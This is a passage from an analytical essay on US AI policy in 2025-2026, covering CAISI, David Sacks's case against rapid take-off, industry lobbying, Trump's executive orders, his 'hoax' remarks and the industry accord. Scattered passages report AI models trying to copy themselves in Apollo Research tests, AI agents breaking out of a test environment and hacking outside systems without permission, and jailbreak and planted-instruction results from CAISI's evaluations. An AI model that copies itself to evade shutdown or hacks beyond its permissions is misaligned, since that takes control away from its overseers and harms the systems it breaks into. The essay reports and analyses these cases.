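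Other recommendations could increase the danger. The White House encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but left the decision to each developer. Open models help academic researchers, including those who work on safety, but a developer cannot recall one after discovering that it can produce useful instructions for making a pathogen.

The White House also wanted the Defense Department to identify tasks that AI could take over. Once an AI system was doing a task successfully, the department should "permanently transition" to it as quickly as practicable. The Lords committee's main existential scenario began in much the same way. Automating the military's paperwork is far from that outcome, and the White House asked elsewhere for military AI to be secure and reliable. But it did not discuss how people would take a task back if the system later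 became untrustworthy.

### CAISI's staff, budget and tests in 2025

The plan gave CAISI more than a dozen tasks, from evaluating Chinese models to helping with technical standards for secure data centres. CAISI would need many skilled people to do them all well.

Evidence about CAISI's resources was mixed. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget year, much less than the £100 million Britain had put into its own institute. When Lutnick announced CAISI, the Commerce Department did not state its budget or staff size. A week later, NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI would remain part of NIST and serve as industry's main contact in the government. The same presentation listed seven changes in NIST's leadership, six of them acting appointments, and NIST also had only an acting director. An agency in that position may struggle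 to recruit researchers whom AI companies can pay several times as much.

CAISI did keep testing AI systems. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An intruder who combined them with another attack could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

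At the end of that month, CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on ability, cost, security and political censorship. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that a stranger had planted in their work. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly harmful requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.

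These are serious security tests, and some of them bear on control in the ordinary sense of whether an attacker can take over a user's agent. But neither the ChatGPT Agent work nor the DeepSeek evaluation tested whether a model would resist its developers without an attacker's help. The DeepSeek evaluation also suited the administration's trade policy, because Lutnick could use it to warn against Chinese models. That doesn't make its numbers wrong, and CAISI was willing to find fault with an American product, ChatGPT Agent, too.

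### Two meanings of "safety"

None of the documents from January to July 2025 contains an argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some of Trump's advisers made such arguments elsewhere that year. When officials explained in these documents what they were removing, they named ideological bias, diversity programmes, misinformation, censorship and regulation.

The removal affected extinction and loss of control mostly because "AI safety" had come to cover them along with other subjects, such as the politeness of chatbots. An official who disliked polite chatbots could delete the word "safety" without having thought about whether AI might escape human control.

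NIST's consortium is an example of how removing safety language could disrupt work that the administration itself wanted. In May 2026 NIST relaunched the consortium without "Safety" in its name, on the action plan's recommendation according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. NIST opened membership to "all interested organizations" and said that much of the earlier work would continue. One of the six new groups would even study bias in generative AI. NIST also announced that it was "restarting" the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which had stopped meeting. Lutnick had called chemical and biological risks demonstrable eleven months earlier.

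## The White House's case against AI alarm in 2025, and the industry's lobbying

President Trump's orders and his AI action plan contained no argument that advanced AI is safe, but two of his advisers made one in August 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI and crypto czar", and Sriram Krishnan was its senior policy adviser on AI. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, which people had awaited for two years, both men wrote on X that forecasts of rapid or imminent AGI had failed. Their posts, though not government reports, are perhaps the closest the administration came that year to giving factual reasons for its lack of alarm.

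### The argument about rapid take-off

According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks posted his argument on 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The full text is in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

Sacks wrote that "Doomers", his word for people who expect AI to bring catastrophe, had predicted a "rapid take-off". In this scenario, the leading model improves itself, leaves its competitors far behind and quickly becomes superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the best models from different companies had similar scores on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking one another with new releases, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off. He also said that some models were becoming better at coding and others at mathematics, so no single model was becoming all-knowing.

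Sacks concluded that the predictions were wrong and that control of AI was more dispersed than many people had expected. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of one dominant AGI. He added that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, because people had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check their output. He used this point against forecasts of mass unemployment, but it also seems to count against the fear that AI systems will turn on their makers.

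Sacks cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Krishnan more bluntly called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", but did not say what he meant by imminent. GPT-5 was fair evidence against AGI arriving within months, but one release could not show much about the next ten years.

Sacks referred only to "the latest releases", but disappointment with GPT-5 probably made his argument more persuasive. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quoted Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who was surprised by how many people in Washington were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Enthusiasm for AGI had also fallen outside government. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super-useful term" and that the AI pioneer Andrew Ng thought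 it was overhyped. Officials could easily have reached their view that summer without being lobbied.

GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, but a very large one on GPT-4, from March 2023. Obsolete compared the GPT models using estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of programming task each could complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Task length grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which came after a gap five months shorter. OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that no single release looked like a dramatic advance.

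Sacks praised the "strong improvement" across the top companies and did not claim that progress had stopped. His case rests on the race being close, so it could hold even if GPT-5 was a bigger advance than people thought.

### Which dangers the argument affects

The argument counts against one scenario, in which a single company or government gets so far ahead that nobody else can check its AI. People who feared this scenario would have seen it as a bad sign if OpenAI had been two years ahead in August 2025 and extending its lead, so a close race should reassure them a little.

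A close race between AI companies should count only slightly against a rapid take-off, because the take-off is supposed to begin once AI can do most of the work of AI research, and hardly anyone thought GPT-5 could do that. Before then, the race could be close whether or not a take-off is coming. A three-month lead might also matter far more once machines do the research than it does while people do it. Sacks could see only the models that companies had chosen to release, and Obsolete pointed out that a company that had automated its own research would have a strong incentive to keep that quiet.

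Other dangers don't depend on anyone pulling ahead. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one sufficiently capable model, and five competing companies give him more models to try. Sacks welcomed open-source models that could deliver 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. Such models are good for customers, but they also shorten the time before anyone who can download a file can get a dangerous capability.

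The balance of power that Srinivasan expected would also not prevent a loss of control if the AI systems did not do what their human partners wanted. Companies train their models in similar ways, so all the models might share a tendency to deceive. Competition could make this worse, because a company that stops to fix a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. The House of Lords committee's scenario, in which people gradually hand over important systems to AI, could also happen without a dominant model.

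Sacks's point about objectives is more interesting, but an AI system can resist its overseers without inventing its own goal. The models that tried to copy themselves in Apollo Research's tests were pursuing a goal the testers had given them. Companies were also trying to sell agents that needed less prompting and checking, and their success would probably weaken any reassurance Sacks's point offered.

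Sacks warned of a different dystopia, in which a "marriage of corporate and state power" uses AI for censorship and control. If such a regime became permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, though Sacks did not call it one. He was right that having several strong companies makes this outcome less likely.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic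 of "regulatory capture"*.

The accusation is hard to reconcile with California's SB 53, the main state law that Anthropic had just supported. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic was one of them, and almost every start-up was exempt. Anthropic still had something to gain, because a company might prefer a law that it could afford and that matched its existing practices.

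In November Sacks extended the charge to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), his evidence came mostly from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that work on existential risk or campaign for strict rules. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They included Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By her count they had given more than $1 billion, by far the most of it through Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy.

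Donors' money did buy access to policymakers. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that officials heard more about extinction in 2023 than they would have without that money.

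Sacks went further and claimed that "propaganda money" had turned the American public against AI. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap is older than the campaign he blamed. In an Ipsos poll from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the figures were 78 and 35 per cent. American opinion had since become slightly more favourable.

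Most of the donors' money had also gone to researchers and policy specialists instead of public outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the funding of online videos as a recent change of strategy. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such videos, far less than a large technology company spends on advertising. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, so any effort by the donors to make ordinary people fear extinction had not been very successful.

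An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that agreement from rich people "isn't an argument against" a serious risk. He is right, and Sacks's investments aren't an argument against Sacks's views on AI risk either.

Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, so their holdings gain value when a company they hope others will regulate succeeds. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, increased its total giving by more than half that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Next Web observed that safety funding ultimately came from "the same handful of companies", whether as shares or as corporate gifts. This gives donors a reason to avoid proposals that would seriously hurt the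 companies, such as a halt to development, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance that those companies will kill everyone.

### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what should go into the AI action plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). These comments are the best written evidence of what companies wanted from the administration. Just Security compared several of them and found that Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, all wanted federal law to override state AI laws.

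Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made the most detailed offer. Companies would voluntarily let the government test their models in return for a single "front door" to the federal government, access to classified intelligence about threats, and protection from liability, including from state rules on "frontier model security". His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The request for protection mattered more for existential risk than anything else in the submission. Lehane told reporters that the incentive for companies should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

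| Who asked | Main requests | What the White House put in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws, a federal "front door", freedom to train on copyrighted work | Possible loss of federal AI money for states with burdensome rules; a central role for CAISI; nothing on copyright |
| Google | Relief from state laws on frontier models, more energy infrastructure, easier visas for specialists | The same pressure on states; faster permits; nothing on visas |
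| Anthropic | Legal authority for the AI Safety Institute, tests for weapons risks, action against chip smuggling | Tests for weapons risks and stronger export enforcement; no new legal authority |
| Meta | Support for open models, freedom to train on public data | Support for open models; nothing on training data |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal instead of state rules for models, laws aimed at harmful uses, help for small developers | Pressure on states; better access to computing power for start-ups |

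Anthropic's lobbying succeeded about as well as its rivals' did, which would be surprising if the White House had simply given its friends what they wanted. The White House's support for open models is weak evidence of Meta's influence, because the Center for Democracy & Technology and CSET, neither of which sells models, had also asked for it.

OpenAI has the best claim to have influenced an official text, though that text was the Commerce Department's June statement on CAISI rather than the action plan. In March, Lehane had suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as the companies' main point of contact with the government. He also wanted the institute to test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" and the government to represent American companies in bodies that set safety standards. Three months later, the department renamed the institute CAISI and gave it versions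 of all three jobs.

The match is close, and the order of events is consistent with OpenAI having influenced the plan. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January, and an official would hardly have needed OpenAI to suggest checking DeepSeek's models for backdoors. Shared wording could also have come from the government, since Lehane opened his submission with a quotation from Trump's January order and repeated a line from Vance's speech in Paris. If the government did copy from the submission, it might not have acknowledged this, because a notice in the submission said the government could reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution".

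However, OpenAI cannot be the source of what Sacks and Krishnan wrote in August. Lehane told the White House that America's AI industry was approaching AGI and saw "no reason" why rapid progress would stop soon. OpenAI used the claim that AGI was near to argue for power stations and relief from regulation.

Andreessen Horowitz is a more plausible source. The firm's warning to the House of Lords about a cartel was close to Sacks's charge against Anthropic. Krishnan had been a partner there until shortly before he joined the White House, and Srinivasan, whom Sacks quoted, was a former partner. But Sacks was among the investors who had held such views for years, so nobody had to lobby him to adopt them. The record shows a group of people who agreed with one another, two of whom then took government jobs.

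### Lobbying, political funds and Sacks's investments

Anthropic, the most safety-minded large developer, and OpenAI, its main rival, each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though that total covers every subject it lobbies on.

Political funds brought in much larger sums. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quoted reporting that the super PAC's contributors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. An allied group, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy. Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored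 a state law on frontier AI safety. Meta also set up its own political funds.

Supporters of regulation had less election money. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Most of the billion dollars in Weiss-Blatt's count paid for research and advocacy by charities, which cannot legally support candidates in the United States, so that figure is not comparable to election spending.

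Leading the Future did not exist when Trump revoked Biden's order or when the White House published the action plan, so it could not have influenced either decision. Personal connections between Trump and tech investors predate the group. Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024, a month before the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. The fundraiser may have influenced that promise, but Republicans also had their own ideological reasons to dislike the order.

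Sacks kept his position at his firm, Craft Ventures, while working for the White House. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers for cryptocurrency and AI, saying that he was selling many of his holdings and that the rest were too small to compromise his work. In November 2025, The New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his remaining investments. Sacks denied any conflict and said that government service had cost him money.

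The waivers made Sacks's participation lawful, but he still had a financial interest in the policy, since many of those companies stood to gain from lighter rules and cheaper computing power. Cédric O had a similar interest while on the French commission, but Sacks had far more power over policy.

### The order on state AI laws

States were the main source of new AI rules in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 pending AI bills by the end of March. Few concerned catastrophic risk, but some of those, in California and New York, were the closest American equivalent to the reporting duty Trump had ended in January.

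Congress twice declined to block these laws, which suggests that the companies' influence in Washington had limits. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Sacks and the White House's science adviser were to draft a law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Trump could not override the state laws himself because that takes an act of Congress,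 as Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote.

In the order, Trump complained that companies faced 50 different sets of rules, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that some laws reached beyond state borders. His main example was Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms. He did not argue that catastrophic risk was small. A draft leaked in November had come closer, describing California's SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The final order omitted that passage, so the White House had apparently considered making the claim officially and decided against it.

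The companies had asked for relief from state laws nine months earlier, and the White House kept pursuing it after the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. This persistence is the strongest sign that the industry influenced policy in 2025. It shows influence on the policy's goal more than on its terms, because Trump did not adopt OpenAI's bargain, in which Lehane had offered voluntary testing in exchange for relief. Trump moved against the state laws without asking the companies for anything in return, although he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard.

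### The reply that China drove the policy

Officials said they were trying to beat China. Sacks argued that Americans' pessimism about AI could lose them the race, and Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for better safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race. The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, an account of the administration's first year, treated out-innovating China as one of the policy's few fixed aims.

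Concern about Chinese progress was genuine and widespread. Just Security found it in nearly every submission it reviewed, including Anthropic's. Companies also used it to argue for other things they wanted. Lehane invoked China to justify relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted books and new data centres. An official who was thinking only about China could therefore have agreed with most of OpenAI's requests, and it would be very hard for an outsider to tell whether concern about China or OpenAI's lobbying had persuaded him.

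Chip policy is a better test, because an American company's interests conflicted there with the simplest way to slow China down. During 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling China its H20 chip, which is good at running AI models. Three days before he signed the order on state laws, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Anthropic, the company Sacks accused of fear-mongering, wanted tighter controls. Sacks argued that selling American chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprives Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, of customers. That strategy is coherent, but it also served Nvidia's commercial interests.

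Some analysts thought the administration had turned to selling American chips and models because it no longer believed AGI was near. The blogger thezvi replied in *GPT-5* that the administration had already been pursuing market share for months when GPT-5 came out, and that "causation doesn't run backwards in time". Trump's order on AI dominance and Vance's Paris speech, which both came months before GPT-5, support his account. Sacks and Krishnan may well have believed what they wrote in August, but they were defending a policy the administration had already chosen.

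Competition with China also does not establish how large the danger is. An official who thought AI had a five per cent chance of killing everyone might still want to race if he was sure that China would build it anyway, with less care.

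## The White House in 2026: new oversight plans and the "hoax" claim

In 2026 President Trump still wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but the evidence about AI had changed. Models had become much better at breaking into computers, and during the summer some AI agents did so without permission. If the administration's scepticism was based on evidence, its position should have changed too. It did change on hacking and, by the autumn, slightly on control. But Trump's position on extinction hardened, and he called the fear a hoax.

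### Mythos and Sacks's departure

Early in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to hack secure systems. It worried officials in a way GPT-5 had not. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* quoted Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS as saying that Mythos had "spooked the federal government".

David Sacks left his post as the White House's AI czar in March. The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* reports that Tina Nguyen of The Verge described his exit as forced, while KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says only that he stepped down. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He was still advising Trump on AI in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

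In May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order on AI oversight, possibly including "a formal government review process" for new models before their release. Nguyen gave three reasons for the change: Mythos, the AI rules that other countries were drafting, and Sacks's departure. The evidence and the staff changed within a few months of each other, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. But Sacks still had influence after he left. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

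Trump signed the order on 2 June. Mitchell called the signed version scaled back, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) both found it nearly identical to the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before the developer shared it with others. The signed order allowed 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. The White House also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

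If the phone calls caused these changes, the industry influenced a detail of a voluntary scheme, gaining up to two months. If the White House had ever wanted a compulsory review, it had evidently dropped the idea before the calls.

### What Trump ordered in June

Trump wrote in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". He told several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government can choose together. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create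 any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Most of the other instructions also concern computer security. Agencies must strengthen their networks, the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

The scheme is a reasonable response to a model like Mythos, because banks and power companies that can use the model first can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. It is much less useful against loss of control, which could happen inside an AI company long before it plans a release. OpenAI found in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Examining a finished model for 30 days would not prevent such an accident.

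Trump's order is narrower than Biden's because its threshold depends only on hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking. The agencies might look for other dangers once they have access to a model, but outsiders can't check because the details of the scheme were still classified in September, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The White House presented the order as part of one continuous effort and did not admit to a change of course. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed the order after Trump's earlier measures and contrasted it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), by contrast, called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation" of frontier AI, although CAISI,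 the Commerce Department's testing centre, was already evaluating models before their release.

### CAISI and the House bill

Trump did not mention CAISI in the June order. The agencies must consult its parent body, NIST, but the NSA's director makes the main decision. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), wrote that the government might build on the tests CAISI was already running with developers' consent. CAISI kept its existing work but gained no formal power from the order, although the White House had given it a central role in the action plan a year earlier.

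The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers, so it is an obvious choice for judging a model's hacking ability, but it is less clear that it would be good at finding out whether a model deceives its developers. Britain's AI Security Institute had more experience with that. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whom The Week also quoted, wrote that the institute was the only government agency Anthropic had trusted with Mythos.

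On 16 June, Republicans on the House science committee published a draft bill, still without a named sponsor, that would have given the American centre a firmer basis. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have NIST run a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The draft replaces "Standards" with "Security" in the centre's name, but its last lines still use the old name.

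The centre's director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could write directly to the National Security Council. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress had provided for the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules. The centre would test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but only if their developers agreed. It could not regulate, and it would close after five years. No government could regulate a company using information that the company had given the centre.

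The text did not mention loss of control. The centre could still study the problem if its director chose to, because its duties would include standards for frontier-system testing, robustness and interpretability, and it would have to tell Congress each year which new capabilities AI might plausibly acquire.

A rival bill, the Frontier Act, proposed by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would put independent government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for shutting down agents in an emergency. As of mid-September, the White House had not formally commented on the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times.

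### "No, I don't have any"

In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. When asked about the warnings, Trump told one reporter that it was "going to be fine" and that "we'll always have something to stop them". On 10 September another reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, and he said, "No, I don't have any," according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). He was worried about losing to China, and estimated the American lead at about a year.

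Four days later, in a series of posts, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on stage, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

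Trump's statement denies the risk more flatly than any other official statement in these cases, with no time limit and no exceptions. The French commission denied the risk only for the AI of 2024, and the Lords committee gave dates and conceded a remote chance.

Trump gave several reasons. He accused Democrats of stoking the panic, but Republicans such as Obernolte and Anna Paulina Luna were backing the Frontier Act. He also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. One possible answer is that they are frightened. Sacks gave a different answer in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Trump could not easily use that answer, because he assumed the rules would hurt the companies asking for them.

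Trump's remaining argument was that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. This argument weakens as the lead grows. If America were a year ahead, it could spend three months making its systems safer and still be nine months ahead, provided that China did not speed up and all the American companies waited.

Trump's remark that people will always have something to stop AI systems is the only one that addresses whether the systems could escape. It would have to hold for AI much more capable than today's. Coxon told CBS News that people could not simply unplug such a system, because it might already have copied itself to other computers. Trump could have disputed this by saying how people would find and stop the copies, but he instead mentioned "a little gear".

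Sacks's position in September is unclear. According to Basu, he and his co-hosts suggested on his podcast that the wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. KUNR, however, reported that he backed the company heads' warnings and the idea of slowing down, and quoted him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The quote sounds more like a challenge to prove they meant it than agreement with their warnings.

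Other people around Trump seem to have been more worried than he was. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The source added that "most of the administration is accelerationist". These claims come from one anonymous person in an industry that was lobbying the government, so they need some corroboration. The June order provides a little, because Trump used it to give the Treasury and the National Cyber Director prominent roles. But the Treasury also oversees banks, so it would have had reason to fear a model like Mythos even without considering an intelligence explosion.

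### The Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump held a lunch for technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

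Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the monitoring is supposed to cover the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and after release, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The text the president signed came much closer to addressing loss of control than his June order did, because it covered AI systems doing things that nobody intended.

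The accord is still weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that it names no auditor and no common testing method. The Seoul commitments included a promise to hold back a dangerous model, but none of the accord's four layers does. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later.

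That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the order, he wanted to improve public opinion of the technology. In an earlier Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

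The new name will make it harder for officials to say that today's AI systems are safe but later ones may not be. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which does not exist yet and is the main worry of people who fear extinction. The order applies the term to everything the law already calls artificial intelligence, including ordinary spam filters.

Trump had also begun to talk to China about the dangers. The Los Angeles Times reported that his administration showed interest in negotiating guardrails during his visit to Beijing in the spring, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that when President Xi Jinping came to Washington in late September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. An incident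 channel would be useful if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital on its own and Beijing took it for an attack by the US government. One can want such a channel without believing that AI might kill everyone, but wanting it fits poorly with the claim that the whole danger is a hoax.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

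Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development. He told The Wall Street Journal that "not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks", particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the country to address them. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because whoever has the best model can find the weaknesses first. The argument is nearly the reverse of the truth for loss of control, because the leader will be the first to build a system that might escape, and being ahead helps only if the leader uses the time to be careful.

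The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) says that the Force must use that time to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

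The Force also commissioned a risk report from the science council that Sacks co-chairs. The council is to examine cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Sixteen months earlier, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not included control in his list of risks. But "model control and accountability" is a vague phrase, and the council could satisfy it by discussing only who should pay when an AI product does damage.

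Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It would restore some of the knowledge the government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order, but mostly about problems that have already happened. The Force's leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". They discussed no new laws or rules, so they would have to punish offenders under existing ones. Kupor mentioned product liability and said the government was not "just going to sit around" waiting for companies to vouch for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

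The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made the memorandum public on 5 November. The task force's main targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This focus covers only the people who use AI, as did the comparison of AI to a sword that Vice President Vance made in Paris.

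### Acting on hacking while denying extinction

Perhaps the administration has simply been consistent in addressing demonstrated harms. In 2025, Lutnick had asked for attention to "demonstrable risks". Mythos proved good at hacking, and an order about hacking followed. Then AI agents broke into outside systems without permission, and the accord and the Force's inquiry covered unintended behaviour. Each time, the government acted a few months after the evidence appeared. A cautious official who thought extinction unproven could defend all of these steps.

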